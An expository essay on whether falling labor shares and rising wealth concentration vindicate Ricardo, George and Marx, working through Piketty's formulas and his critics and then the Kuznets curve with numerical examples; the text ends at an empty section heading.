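# Falling labor share and rising wealth concentration as a late test of predictions about capital

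## What was predicted about capital and why the predictions were judged wrong

The capital-concentration thesis is the claim that accumulation in a market economy tends by itself to raise capital's share of income, the concentration of ownership, or both. It dates to nineteenth-century political economy, when David Ricardo, Karl Marx and Henry George, who disagreed about much else, each expected growth to favor owners over workers. By the 1950s many economists thought the evidence contradicted them. Wages had risen, the split of income between labor and capital looked stable, and the richest were receiving a smaller share of income. Since about 1980 labor's share has fallen in many countries and the share going to the richest has risen in several, which has reopened the argument about a century late. The episode is also a precedent for gradual disempowerment, the newer claim that people could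 lose influence step by step as AI replaces the human work that institutions depend on.

### Income by source and income by person

Economists divide income in two ways. The factor distribution divides it by source. The labor share is pay for work (wages, benefits and an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their work), and the capital share is everything else, including profit, interest and rent. The personal distribution divides income from all sources by recipient. Economists often summarize it with the top share, the percentage going to a group such as the richest 1%. Wealth, which is what people own rather than what they receive in a year, also has a personal distribution.

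An invented economy of ten households shows how loosely these are connected. The households produce 1,000 a year, of which 700 is wages and 300 is income from capital. At the start, they all have equal earnings and equal wealth. The table follows one of them, household A.

| Situation | Labor share | A's wages | A's capital income | A's share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay, equal ownership | 70% | 70 | 30 | 10% |
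| Capital's share rises, ownership still equal | 60% | 60 | 40 | 10% |
| A's pay soars at the others' expense, ownership still equal | 70% | 250 | 30 | 28% |
| Equal pay, but A owns all the capital | 70% | 70 | 300 | 37% |
| Equal pay, A owns everything, capital's share rises | 60% | 60 | 400 | 46% |

If ten points of income move from labor to capital under equal ownership, the labor share falls but no household gains relative to another. A large raise for A, by contrast, increases inequality without changing the labor share. A household's share of income equals its share of all wages times the labor share, plus its share of all capital income times the capital share. Moving one point of income from labor to capital therefore raises A's share by the gap between its share of capital and its share of wages. That gap is zero under equal ownership and nine tenths of a point if A owns all the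 capital. In real economies a few people own much of the capital, so a rising capital share does normally increase inequality. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*, a 2017 primer, makes this point but attributes much of the recent rise in inequality to the labor income of the top 1%.

Neither distribution measures living standards. If output in the invented economy doubled to 2,000 while the labor share fell to 60%, total wages would rise from 700 to 1,200. Much of the later dispute over the nineteenth-century forecasts depends on the fact that total wages can rise while labor's share falls.

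### Ricardo and George: the landowner gains

Ricardo called the laws of distribution "the principal problem in Political Economy" in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He considered three classes: landowners, who receive rent; owners of capital, who receive profit; and laborers, who receive wages.

Ricardo's theory of rent starts from land of unequal quality. In his example, after supporting the laborers, the same outlay yields 100 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) on the best land, 90 on the second grade and 80 on the third. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays rent for it. Once a growing population forces farmers onto the second grade, a farmer keeps 90 quarters whether he pays 10 to use the best land or works the second grade rent-free, so the best land rents for 10. When cultivation reaches the third grade, the rent on the best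 land rises to 20 and the second grade begins to earn 10.

The price of corn depends on the cost of growing it on the worst land in use. When corn becomes more expensive, money wages rise because laborers must eat, and higher wages reduce profits. Ricardo gave the example of a farm on good land where ten men raise 180 quarters of corn. At £4 a quarter, the crop sells for £720. The men receive £240 and the farmer keeps £480. In the limiting case, corn costs £20 a quarter and the crop sells for £3,600. The landlord then takes £2,880, the men take £720, and the farmer gets nothing. Measured in corn, the men's share falls from 60 quarters to 36, or from a third of the crop to a fifth.

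Ricardo's forecast is one of a rising capital share only if that term covers all income not paid for work, because landowners gain and capitalists are the main losers. Even then, the result is less clear for a whole country than for one good farm. The worst land in use pays no rent, and by that stage its entire crop would go to wages, so the national split depends on how much good land there is.

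Ricardo also qualified his prediction. He said he had picked his figures at random to illustrate a principle, and corn would never settle at £20 because people would stop accumulating capital long before profits reached zero. But he thought that by then almost everything left after wages would belong to landowners and the receivers of tithes and taxes. He also wrote that better machinery and farming methods check the fall in profits "at repeated intervals", and he expected rent to grow slowly in countries that import freely.

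Sixty years later George, in *Progress and Poverty*, adopted Ricardo's theory of rent but dropped its main qualification. Ricardo had argued that an improvement in farming lowers rent, at least until population catches up, because it lets farmers abandon the poorest land. George argued that every gain in productive power raises what people will pay for access to land, and that speculators who anticipate further gains push rent higher still. In his chapter *The Statics of the Problem Thus Explained*, rent grows at the expense of both wages and interest, so capitalists do no better than workers. Francis Walker, an American economist and a critic of George, credited him with originality, and wrote in *Henry George's Social Fallacies* that he knew of no other writer who had given rent nearly as much importance.

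George was inconsistent about what would happen to wages. In his chapter *Wages and the Law of Wages*, he used "wages" to mean a proportion of output, which can shrink while the quantity a worker receives grows. But he also wrote that wages constantly tend toward a bare living. He asserted that wages had fallen everywhere "as a proportion of the produce", citing estimates of rising rents (a 14-fold increase in English farm rents, measured in wheat, over 500 years) and of labor's rising efficiency. He had no data series for the proportion itself, and in 1879 hardly anyone did.

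### Marx: accumulation and the merging of capitals

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx divided a capitalist's outlay into constant capital, which buys machinery, buildings and materials, and variable capital, which pays wages. He argued that technical progress shifts the outlay toward constant capital. In his example, a capital of £6,000, half of it spent on wages, grows to £18,000, of which only a fifth goes on wages. Capital triples, while the wage fund rises by 20%, from £3,000 to £3,600. Marx predicted that as this shift continued, accumulation would create a "reserve army" of unemployed and half-employed workers whose competition would hold wages down.

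It is tempting to read the fall from a half to a fifth as a falling labor share. It isn't one. Those fractions describe what capitalists lay out, and the labor share describes how income divides. Write c for constant capital, v for wages and s for surplus value, which is what the capitalist keeps out of the new value that workers create. If capital turns over once a year, then

labor share = v / (v + s), and rate of profit = s / (c + v).

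With c, v and s all at 50, the labor share and the rate of profit are both 50%. If c rises to 200 while v and s stay the same, the rate of profit falls to 20% but the labor share stays at 50%. The labor share depends only on s/v, which Marx called the rate of exploitation.

Joan Robinson, a Cambridge economist sympathetic to much of Marx's project, showed in *An Essay on Marxian Economics* (1942) that he left two incompatible arguments about that ratio. His law of the falling rate of profit assumes a constant rate of exploitation, so labor receives a constant share of a growing total and real wages rise with productivity. But in his theory of wages, real wages stay roughly flat, so rising productivity pushes the rate of exploitation up without limit and the labor share toward zero. It is therefore much harder to defend both the falling rate of profit and the falling labor share than to defend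 either one alone.

Marx's phrase "relative wages" is ambiguous. In *Wage Labour and Capital*, he introduced wages and profit as shares in what the worker produces, which is close to the modern labor share. In the clearest example, from *Value, Price and Profit*, the wage falls from three shillings to two and profit rises from three to four, but the worker lives exactly as before because necessaries are cheaper. Labor's share of the six-shilling product falls from a half to a third. But Marx also wrote that relative wages fall if wages rise 5% while profits rise 30%. If "wages" there means pay per worker and "profits" means total profits, labor's share need not fall. With 25% more workers, the total wage bill would grow by about 31%, and in the same passage Marx says that rapid accumulation increases the number of workers. It is also unclear whether he thought relative wages "may" fall or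 must fall for profits to grow quickly. The labor-share reading is the most natural and the easiest to check against national accounts, but defenders and critics who choose another reading also have some support in the text.

Marx was much more definite about ownership and the size of firms. He distinguished two processes, concentration and centralization. Concentration is the growth of individual capitals as their owners reinvest profits. It is slow, and the growth of total wealth limits it. It is also counteracted as families divide their property and new capitals split off from old ones, so the number of capitalists may increase. In centralization, existing capitals merge or absorb one another, which requires no growth. Competition drives centralization because large producers can undersell small ones, and credit drives it by collecting scattered savings into a few hands. Its limit in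 any society would be a single capitalist or company holding all the capital. In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, Marx added that a falling rate of profit speeds up the ruin of small capitalists.

Marx's favorite example of centralization was the joint-stock company, without which, he said, the world would still be waiting for railways. He held that the economic effect is the same whether capitals fuse by conquest or by forming a company. That is plausible for the scale of production. But scale does not by itself determine who ends up rich, since thousands of people may own shares in one enormous railway company.

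### Six claims

These writers predicted different things for different reasons, so a single verdict on "the thesis" would not be very useful. This report divides it into six claims and uses the same numbering for them from here on.

1. Capital's share of income rises. Marx predicted this on the labor-share reading of relative wages. Ricardo and George predicted it only if land rent counts as capital income.
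2. Ownership of wealth concentrates. Marx expected large capitalists to expropriate small ones, and George wrote that wealth "tends to greater and greater aggregations". Ricardo expected landowners to grow richer as a class, which is compatible with there being just as many of them.
3. Production gathers in fewer, larger firms. This is Marx's claim alone.
4. Accumulation itself is the cause. Marx is again the clearest case. In Ricardo accumulation works through population growth and scarce fertile land, while George put the blame on private ownership of land.
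5. The tendency is universal across market economies. George thought he saw it under every kind of government, tariff and currency, wherever land was private property. Marx presented his version as a law of capitalist production as such.
6. It does not correct itself. In Marx's account the self-correction works against labor: if wages rise far enough to blunt the motive for gain, accumulation slackens, demand for labor drops and wages come back down. Ricardo's process does eventually stop, when profits become too low to reward saving, but it stops with the landlords on top.

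Claims 1 to 3 describe outcomes that statisticians can in principle measure. Claims 4 to 6 are about causes and scope, and they can be false even if all three outcomes occur.

### The case for refutation

Rising real wages did the most damage to Marx's reputation, because the *Communist Manifesto* had predicted that wages would fall and *Capital*, on Robinson's reading, had predicted no appreciable rise. But real wages concern the absolute condition of workers, and their rise doesn't contradict any of the six claims. Robinson therefore insisted on watching labor's relative share of output.

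Labor's share of income seemed stable. Arthur Bowley, a British statistician, had found that the division of British income between work and property was roughly constant in the decades before 1914. In *Relative Movements of Real Wages and Output*, Keynes (1939) called the stability of labor's proportion "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics (quoted in Grossman and Oberfield 2022, *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*). He thought it held regardless of the level of output or the phase of the business cycle. Several statistical studies in the 1940s and 1950s also found the share stable, and in 1961 Nicholas Kaldor, another Cambridge economist, put it first in his list of "stylized facts" about growth.

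This is strong, direct evidence against claim 1 for the period it covers. If a rising capital share were a universal tendency of accumulation, it should have appeared during several decades of heavy accumulation in the most advanced economies. The evidence cannot exclude a tendency that operates later or under other conditions, because neither Ricardo nor Marx attached a date to his forecast. The lack of a date prevents the forecasts from being refuted, but also makes them less informative.

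In the United States, Britain and France, the richest 1% also received a much smaller share of all income in the 1970s than just before the First World War, and the largest fortunes made up a smaller share of all wealth. Simon Kuznets, the American economist who had assembled much of the early evidence, had already suggested in the 1950s that inequality first rises and later falls as economies develop. The decline in top shares counts against claim 2, that ownership concentrates. Whether it also counts against claim 6 depends on its cause. It does if markets produced the equalization by themselves, because the process would then correct itself, but claim 6 could still be true if wars and taxes were responsible. Claim 3, about the size of firms, played little part in the refutation, since neither a stable labor share nor a falling top share measures how many firms there are.

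Economists had no settled explanation for the stable share, and some who had observed it were uneasy about it. Money and Banking quotes Keynes as calling the result "a bit of a miracle". Robert Solow replied in 1958 that, like most miracles, it might be an optical illusion, and pointed to large differences between sectors beneath the steady total. Robinson had already concluded that nobody had found a law governing the division of income between classes.

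Most economists instead built the stability of shares into their theories. Kaldor (1956) held that no hypothesis about distribution could be satisfactory unless it accounted for a century of relatively stable shares. Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas had proposed their production function in 1928, partly because, as Grossman and Oberfield note, it captured the constancy of shares at the time. It became a standard tool for studying growth. In its usual competitive form, a fixed exponent sets capital's share, so the share stays the same however much capital people accumulate. An economist working with that function could not have found claim 1 to be true, even if it was.

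## How accumulation could raise capital's share of income

Unlike economists who used the Cobb-Douglas function, the French economist Thomas Piketty did not take a constant capital share for granted. His 2014 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* contains the best-known modern version of the capital-concentration thesis. It makes two arguments that readers often confuse. One is about how income divides between capital and labor (claim 1), and the other is about how the gaps between fortunes widen (claim 2). In both, slow growth drives the change, but either argument could be right without the other.

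### Piketty's two relations

Piketty's first relation is

capital share = r × wealth-income ratio.

If private wealth is worth four years of national income and earns an average return r of 7.5%, its owners receive 4 × 7.5% = 30% of national income. This relationship holds by definition, so we can't predict anything from it alone.

The second relation concerns where the wealth-income ratio settles. Suppose people save a constant fraction s of national income, over and above what they spend on replacing worn-out capital. Wealth then grows each year by s × income. The ratio stops moving once wealth grows at the same rate g as income, which happens when s × income = g × wealth. Rearranging gives

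long-run wealth-income ratio = s / g.

If people save 12% of income and income grows by 3% a year, the ratio of wealth to income settles at 4. Out of an income of 100, people add 12 to wealth of 400, which is just enough for wealth to grow by 3%. If growth then drops to 1.5% and people still save 12%, wealth grows faster than income until the ratio doubles to 8. At that point, people with an income of 100 have wealth of 800, and the 12 they save increases their wealth by only 1.5%.

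The ratio rises slowly. At 1.5% growth, it takes nearly half a century to go from 4 to 6 and about as long again to reach 7. The formula also leaves out changes in the price of existing assets, which can move the ratio much faster. In *Capital is Back*, Piketty and Zucman (2014) used both accumulation and price changes to explain why wealth-income ratios have recovered in rich countries. According to Piketty (2015), in *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, private wealth in Europe was worth six or seven years of national income before the First World War, two or three in the 1950s, and five or six in the 2000s. The ratio changed much less in the United States.

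### How far the return falls

Combining the relations gives a capital share of r × s/g. If r stayed at 7.5% while s/g rose from 4 to 8, capital's share would double from 30% to 60%. But r normally falls as capital accumulates, because with the same number of workers, each additional machine or building adds less to output than the last one. When s/g doubles, capital's share rises only if r falls by less than half.

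How much r falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labor. If labor becomes 10% more expensive relative to capital and firms respond by using 5% more capital per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. If they use 15% more, it is about 1.5. A haulage company with one truck per driver gains almost nothing from a second truck per driver, so the return on trucks falls quickly. A supermarket that can replace cashiers with self-service tills can profitably add tills for longer.

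The standard way to write this down is a production function with a constant elasticity σ, which Piketty gives in a footnote:

Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and a is a constant. Under perfect competition capital earns its marginal product, the output that one more unit adds. If β is the wealth-income ratio, this works out as

r = a × β^(−1/σ), and capital share = r × β = a × β^((σ−1)/σ).

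Doubling β therefore multiplies capital's share by 2^((σ−1)/σ). The table applies this to an economy that starts with a β of 4, a return of 7.5% and a capital share of 30%.

| Elasticity | r after the ratio doubles | Capital share after the ratio doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 15% |
| 1 | 3.75% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| Infinite (r does not fall) | 7.5% | 60% |

An elasticity of 1 is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which the fall in r cancels the growth in wealth. If the elasticity is below 1, accumulating more capital reduces the share of income that goes to its owners. So slow growth and steady saving are not enough for claim 1. Raval, an economist who has estimated the elasticity, stresses that Piketty's model predicts a rising capital share only if the elasticity is high enough.

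### Gross and net elasticities

The elasticities in the table are net, meaning they describe national income after subtracting depreciation. Net income is the right measure of what people can spend. Most researchers estimate gross elasticities, which describe output before subtracting depreciation, and the two differ more than one might expect.

Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, explains why. Suppose capital earns a gross return of 10% and loses 5% of its value each year to wear, leaving a net return of 5%. If accumulation reduces the gross return by a tenth, to 9%, wear still takes 5 points and the net return drops to 4%, a fall of a fifth. The same diminishing returns therefore take a larger proportional bite out of net income from capital. Rognlie derives the exact relation:

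net elasticity = gross elasticity × (net return / gross return) × (gross output / net output).

For the United States, Rognlie assumes a net return of 5%, depreciation of 4% and gross output 1.19 times net output. The conversion factor is (5/9) × 1.19, or about 0.66. A net elasticity of 1.5, the value in the table that takes capital's share from 30% to 38%, therefore requires a gross elasticity of about 2.27. Even a gross elasticity of 1.5 barely keeps the net share steady at first, and the factor shrinks further as capital accumulates. In Rognlie's calculations, doubling the ratio of capital to net income halves capital's net share when the gross elasticity is 1, lowers it slightly at 1.5 and raises it slightly at 2. To get a large increase, of a little over half, he has to assume a gross elasticity of 4.

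### What researchers have estimated

Few estimates are nearly that high. Rognlie tabulates 31 gross elasticities from a 2008 survey by the economist Robert Chirinko. The median is 0.52, 26 of the 31 are below 1, and only one is above 2. A 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues covers 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. Trammell writes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the review finds robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labor. Trammell also cites Oberfield and Raval (2021) for direct evidence from firms and industries that capital's marginal product falls quickly as capital becomes more plentiful.

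The thousands of estimates come from only 77 studies, so they aren't all independent, and they may be less informative about the long run. A firm with a given factory has limited ways to swap workers for machines this year. Over several decades, engineers can design new machines in response to what labor and capital cost, and a forecast about the next century needs an elasticity that includes those responses. In *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2015) acknowledge that this could push the long-run elasticity above 1, although they also cite work by Chirinko and a co-author that finds it well below 1 even in the long run. They knew of one recent paper with an estimate above 1, in which Karabarbounis and Neiman compared long-run changes in the price of investment goods across countries. The evidence against a high elasticity is therefore strong for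 existing technology but somewhat weaker over the long horizon Piketty cares about.

Piketty infers the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from historical data rather than firm-level data. Wealth-income ratios and capital shares have tended to move together in the long run, and both have risen in recent decades. Piketty argues that in a model with one good and perfect competition, only an elasticity somewhat above 1 can produce that pattern.

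The inference is fragile because it treats a rise in the value of wealth as a rise in the amount of capital. If a town builds nothing while rents go up by half and house prices double, the wealth-income ratio and capital's share both rise, but nobody has substituted capital for labor. Rognlie shows that price changes tend to make the ratio and the share move together whatever the elasticity of substitution is. When he removes price changes from the data for the eight rich countries that Piketty and Zucman studied, nearly all of the increase in the average wealth-income ratio disappears. In later work, Rognlie (2016) finds that scarcity and the cost of housing fit the data better than accumulation does.

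Piketty writes that a high elasticity is not his favored explanation, and that the important capital-intensive sectors are still traditional ones such as real estate and energy. He prefers a model with several sectors, in which relative prices and bargaining power change over time. In a passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* (2015), he names declining unions, globalization and competition between countries for investment as more plausible causes of the rising capital share. He adds that economists who insist on the standard model need an elasticity only "slightly above 1". By his own formula, though, with an elasticity of 1.1, doubling the capital-income ratio raises capital's share from 30% to just 32%, so a substantial increase would require an elasticity more than slightly above 1.

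His preferred explanation may well be right about recent decades, but it conflicts with part of the capital-concentration thesis. If capital's share rises because land has become scarce or unions have weakened, claim 1 is true for the period, but claim 4, that accumulation itself is the cause, is not.

### Would people keep saving as growth slows?

The elasticity matters only if the wealth-income ratio rises. Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, accept the formula s/g, where s is the net saving rate, but doubt that s would stay constant as g falls. People must also replace capital that wears out, which takes a larger share of income as the ratio of capital to income rises. Holding net saving at 12% while growth declines therefore requires them to set aside an ever larger part of gross output.

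Krusell and Smith give formulas for converting between net and gross saving rates. The table applies them to the example of 12% net saving, assuming that 5% of capital wears out each year. The last column shows what happens if people instead keep their gross saving rate constant, as in the textbook growth model.

| Growth | Gross saving needed for 12% net saving | Ratio with 12% net saving | Ratio with gross saving fixed at 27% |
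|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 27% | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5% | 37% | 8 | 5.2 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 24 | 6.4 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 100% | No limit | 7.3 |

If the net saving rate stayed constant as growth approached zero, people would eventually devote all of GDP to building and replacing capital and consume nothing. If the gross saving rate stayed constant instead, halving growth would raise the capital-income ratio from 4 to 5.2, rather than to 8 as it would with a constant net rate. Capital's share of income would then rise only from 30% to about 33%, even if the net elasticity of substitution between capital and labor were 1.5.

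Krusell and Smith also argue from the theory of how households plan. If wages and the return on savings are constant, a household that wants steady consumption spends its wages and the income from its assets but not the assets themselves. Its net saving is zero, so in an economy without growth no household needs to add to its wealth. American data since 1950 broadly fit this theory, since net saving drifted toward zero as growth slowed, and both gross and net saving were higher in the faster-growing decades.

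The evidence is weaker than the theory, since it consists of six decade averages from one country. Krusell and Smith acknowledge that Piketty and Zucman's figures for several rich countries between 1970 and 2010 show no systematic relation between growth and net saving. They respond that countries differ in their attitudes to saving and in much else, so a proper test would follow each country over a longer period. Piketty's assumption of a constant net saving rate is old-fashioned but hardly eccentric, since Robert Solow also made it in his founding 1956 paper on growth theory.

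Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, criticized an earlier version of the argument in Equitable Growth's *Department of “Huh?!”* because it assumed that 10% of capital wears out each year, when 3% or 5% would be more realistic. James Hamilton, who had independently made the same criticism of Piketty, replied in Econbrowser's *Educating Brad DeLong* (2014) that the absurd conclusion at zero growth follows from any positive depreciation rate. Hamilton is right about zero growth, but the rate does matter while growth is still positive, as DeLong says. Even a low rate doesn't produce the doubling, though. If gross saving stays constant in the worked example, halving growth raises the ratio from 4 to 5.6 with 3% depreciation, and to 4.8 with 10%.

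The objection is strongest when growth is close to zero. At 1.5% growth, gross saving of 37% would be very high for a rich country but not impossible, so Krusell and Smith have shown only that a doubling is unlikely. The more modest prediction that the ratio rises as growth slows still holds in every version of the model.

### How r above g spreads fortunes apart

The gap between r and g belongs to a separate argument about who owns the wealth. Suppose r is 5% a year and g is 1%, and three families have equal fortunes and no other income. The first reinvests a fifth of its capital income and spends the rest, so its fortune grows by 1% a year and keeps pace with the economy. The second reinvests everything, and after 50 years its fortune has grown about sevenfold relative to the economy. The third spends all its capital income, and over the same period its fortune shrinks to about three fifths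 of its original size relative to the economy.

All three families face the same r and g and differ only in how much they save. Unequal returns can have the same effect. If two families each spend 4% of their wealth every year, the wealth of the one earning 5% grows as fast as the economy, while the one earning 7% nearly triples its wealth relative to the economy in 50 years. When r > g, a family can live well on part of its capital income and its wealth can still grow faster than the economy. If r were below g, the family's wealth would grow more slowly than the economy even if it reinvested all of that income.

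The condition r > g does not by itself make wealth unequal. Piketty points out that it holds in standard models where every family owns the same amount. To produce concentration, he adds shocks that affect families differently: some have many children and must split the inheritance, some invest badly, some earn high wages, and some care more than others about leaving a fortune. A larger gap between r and g amplifies the inequality these shocks create, because a family that gets ahead loses its lead more slowly. Bad luck and large families keep breaking up fortunes, so wealth inequality settles at a finite level, which rises steeply with the gap.

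In one of Piketty's simulations, widening the gap between r and g from 2 to 3 points raises the average wealth of people above a high threshold from 2.28 to 3.25 times that threshold. He equates this with moving from the richest 1% owning 20–30% of wealth, as in Europe or the United States today, to their owning 50–60%, as in Europe before 1914. If so, small changes in r or g could have very large effects. But the shocks in this simulation are differences in people's taste for saving, so the result already depends partly on unequal saving. Piketty and Zucman find in *Wealth and Inheritance in the Long Run* that concentration increases with the after-tax gap across a wide range of models. In *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, Piketty (2025) accepts that r > g "needs to be magnified by other factors", typically unequal saving rates or unequal returns, to account for large concentrations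 of wealth.

The rich tend to save more, and there is some evidence that they also earn higher returns. Trammell recounts Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Piketty also cites rankings of billionaires, which suggest that the largest fortunes grew by 6–7% a year after inflation while average wealth grew by 1–2%. But these rankings track positions rather than families. The person in tenth place today may not have been on the list 20 years ago, so the growth of the tenth-largest fortune may partly reflect new entrepreneurs overtaking old heirs.

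Slower growth would not necessarily widen the gap between r and g, because r falls too. In the worked example, the gap starts at 4.5 points. After growth halves and the wealth-income ratio doubles, it is 3.2 points if the elasticity is 1.5, and 2.25 points if the elasticity is 1. The gap would widen only if the net elasticity were above about 3. An elasticity of 1.5 would therefore raise capital's share of income but narrow the gap that is supposed to concentrate ownership. Rognlie reaches a similar result with different starting values.

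Krusell and Smith reach the same conclusion using a standard model in which households choose how much to save. When growth falls from 0.7% a quarter to zero, the ratio of capital to output rises by about a third, but the return on capital (r) falls almost exactly as much as growth (g), and the richest 1% still own about 21% of wealth. Overall wealth inequality declines slightly because poorer households save more against unemployment. The model holds unemployment benefits fixed as incomes rise, and Krusell and Smith expect that this decline would vanish if benefits kept up. Piketty has other reasons to expect a wider gap between r and g. One, which is plausible but depends on tax policy, is that countries competing to attract capital would lower taxes on it and so raise the after-tax return.

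### Laws that leave out politics

Acemoglu and Robinson's critique centers on policy. They argue that Ricardo, Marx and Piketty each turned the trends of their own time into a general law and neglected how technology and political institutions change, often in response to inequality itself. Ricardo wrote after a period of rapidly rising rents in Britain, but land's share of national income soon began a long decline. A wider franchise after 1832 helped bring about the repeal of Britain's corn tariffs in 1846, and the repeal lowered the price of bread and undermined rents. In the United States after the Civil War, giant companies came to control more than 70% of some markets, much as Marx's account of centralization would suggest. Popular anger then led to antitrust laws, and the government had broken up Standard Oil by 1911. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, claim 6 fails because voters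 and legislatures correct such trends, whether or not markets also do.

They also test directly whether r − g drives inequality, which they measure as the share of income going to the richest 1%. If it does, that share should rise more where the gap is larger. Their data cover up to 28 countries, and the longest series runs from 1870 to 2012. They measure the gap in three ways. The first assumes that r is the same everywhere, so only growth rates differ. The second takes r from government bond yields, and the third takes it from estimates of capital's marginal product. In annual data, the relation is negative with the first two measures, and it is statistically significant with bond yields. With the third measure, the estimated effect is sometimes positive but not significant. Comparisons over 10 and 20 years also show no clear relation.

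This is a fair test of r − g as an explanation for recent changes in top incomes, and r − g fails it, but it is a much weaker test of the theory about wealth. Top incomes include salaries, and Piketty says that r > g is no use for explaining inequality in pay, which he thinks caused most of the rise in American top shares between 1980 and 2010. Differences in wealth also take generations to build up, so 20 years may be too short. The method compares countries in the same years, which removes the effect of anything that happened to all of them at once, such as a worldwide slowdown. Acemoglu and Robinson add that their sample lacks the losses that wars and stock market crashes inflicted on owners of capital. They claim only a correlation, and they think a higher r probably does push toward inequality.

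The comparison of Sweden and South Africa in Acemoglu and Robinson's "The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism" is more awkward for its argument than the paper acknowledges. In both countries the top 1% share of income fell for most of the twentieth century and rose after the 1980s, although Sweden built a social democracy and South Africa a racial dictatorship. The paper concludes that top shares can miss most of what matters about inequality. That is surely correct for South Africa, where a 1913 law assigned 93% of the land to the "white economy". But many of the forecasts concern the top share itself, and that share followed much the same trend under very different institutions.

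Piketty replies that he does not regard r > g as the only or even the primary tool for explaining inequality in the twentieth century or forecasting it in the twenty-first. He says institutions and political shocks played a major role and probably will again. This is in tension with a line from his book, quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson, that after the French Revolution the form of the regime "was of little moment compared with the inequality r > g". The later position is easier to defend. It also means that predicting how concentrated wealth will become over the coming century requires forecasting taxes, wars and inheritance law, even if the saving rate, r and g are known.

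## The Kuznets curve and the forecast of falling inequality

The best-known forecast of the 1950s was the optimistic Kuznets curve, on which income inequality rises while a country industrializes and falls once it has grown rich. Kuznets proposed this only tentatively. If it were a law, claim 6 would be false, because growth would eventually undo the inequality it had caused.

### What Kuznets knew in 1955

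*Economic Growth and Income Inequality* (Kuznets, 1955) gives figures for three countries, all for income before direct taxes. In the United States, the richest 5% of families received 31% of income in 1929 and about 20% by the late 1940s. In Britain, the top 5% received 46% in 1880, 43% shortly before the First World War and 24% in 1947. The German figures were less clear. Between 1875 and 1913, the share of the top 5% rose slightly in Prussia, while the distribution barely changed in Saxony. Inequality in Germany as a whole then fell sharply by the 1920s, apparently because war and inflation had wiped out large fortunes, and began to return to its prewar level in the 1930s.

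In these numbers, inequality is roughly stable and then falls, with no clear rise beforehand. Kuznets inferred that it had probably widened during the early, disruptive phase of industrialization. He suggested dates for this widening (about 1780 to 1850 in England, and 1840 to 1890 in the United States), but wrote that nobody had adequate evidence to check the idea. One older Prussian series did show widening between 1854 and 1875, but he could not judge its reliability and left it in a footnote. He estimated that the paper was about 5 percent evidence and 95 percent speculation, and admitted that wishful thinking might have influenced some of it.

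The fall puzzled Kuznets because he expected wealth to concentrate. The top 5% of Americans did almost two thirds of all personal saving, and saving was even more unequal than property ownership. Other things being equal, the rich should therefore have owned a growing share of all assets, which is claim 2. Kuznets listed several forces that might offset this. Governments tax inheritances, and inflation erodes old wealth. The rich had started having smaller families earlier than the poor, so by 1920 the descendants of the top 5% of 1870 were well under 5% of the population. New industries overtake the ones in which established families hold their money. Much top income is also pay for professional or entrepreneurial work, which heirs can't easily match. Kuznets said he did not know whether these forces outweighed concentrated saving. He accepted a version of the mechanism behind the capital-concentration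 thesis and doubted only that it would outweigh the forces against it.

### People moving from farm to city

Readers mostly remembered a different part of the paper, about the shift of population out of agriculture. Suppose everyone in the countryside earns 100 and everyone in the city earns 200, and people gradually move. If p is the urban share of the population, city dwellers receive 2p/(1+p) of all income. The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality that equals 0 when all incomes are the same. With two groups and no inequality inside either, it is the richer group's share of income minus its share of the population:

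Gini = 2p/(1+p) − p = p(1−p)/(1+p).

| Urban share of population | Urban share of income | Gini, city pays double | Gini, city pays four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 33% | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 41% | 59% | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 82% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Early on, each person who moves to the city joins a small, well-paid minority, so the Gini rises even though nobody has become poorer. Later, each move shrinks a small, poor minority, and the Gini falls. If city pay is double rural pay, the Gini peaks at an urban share of 41%. If city pay is four times rural pay, the peak is higher and comes earlier, at an urban share of one third.

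The eventual fall in inequality is much less certain when incomes also vary within each sector. Kuznets worked through examples with such variation, measuring inequality as the income share of the richest fifth minus that of the poorest fifth. In the version he found plausible, incomes are more unequal in the city than on the farm. If average income is also twice as high in the city, this measure is 28 points when 20% of people have left agriculture, 36 points when half have, and still 34 points when 80% have. If average income is four times as high, the measure ends below its starting level. But in both cases the poorest fifth's share of income falls at every step.

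Ravallion and Chen (2021), in *Is that Really a Kuznets Curve?*, derive the exact condition for a turning point using another measure, the mean log deviation, which is the average of the logarithm of mean income divided by each person's income. If the city pays k times as much as the countryside, inequality eventually turns down only if

urban deviation − rural deviation < ln k + 1/k − 1.

For k = 2, the right-hand side is 0.19. If inequality within the city exceeds inequality within the countryside by more than that, overall inequality keeps rising until everyone has moved to the city.

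Kuznets noticed that his examples did not match his data, in which the poorer groups had held or increased their share. He concluded that incomes within cities must have become more equal. He thought people born in the city were better placed to organize and get ahead than new arrivals had been, and that the growing political power of poorer voters had led to protective legislation. The shift out of farming explains little of the fall in inequality that he documented. In the two-sector model where urban pay is double rural pay, raising the urban share from 55% to 65% lowers the Gini by only 0.02, whereas the American top 5% lost about a third of their income share in under twenty years.

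### From conjecture to expectation

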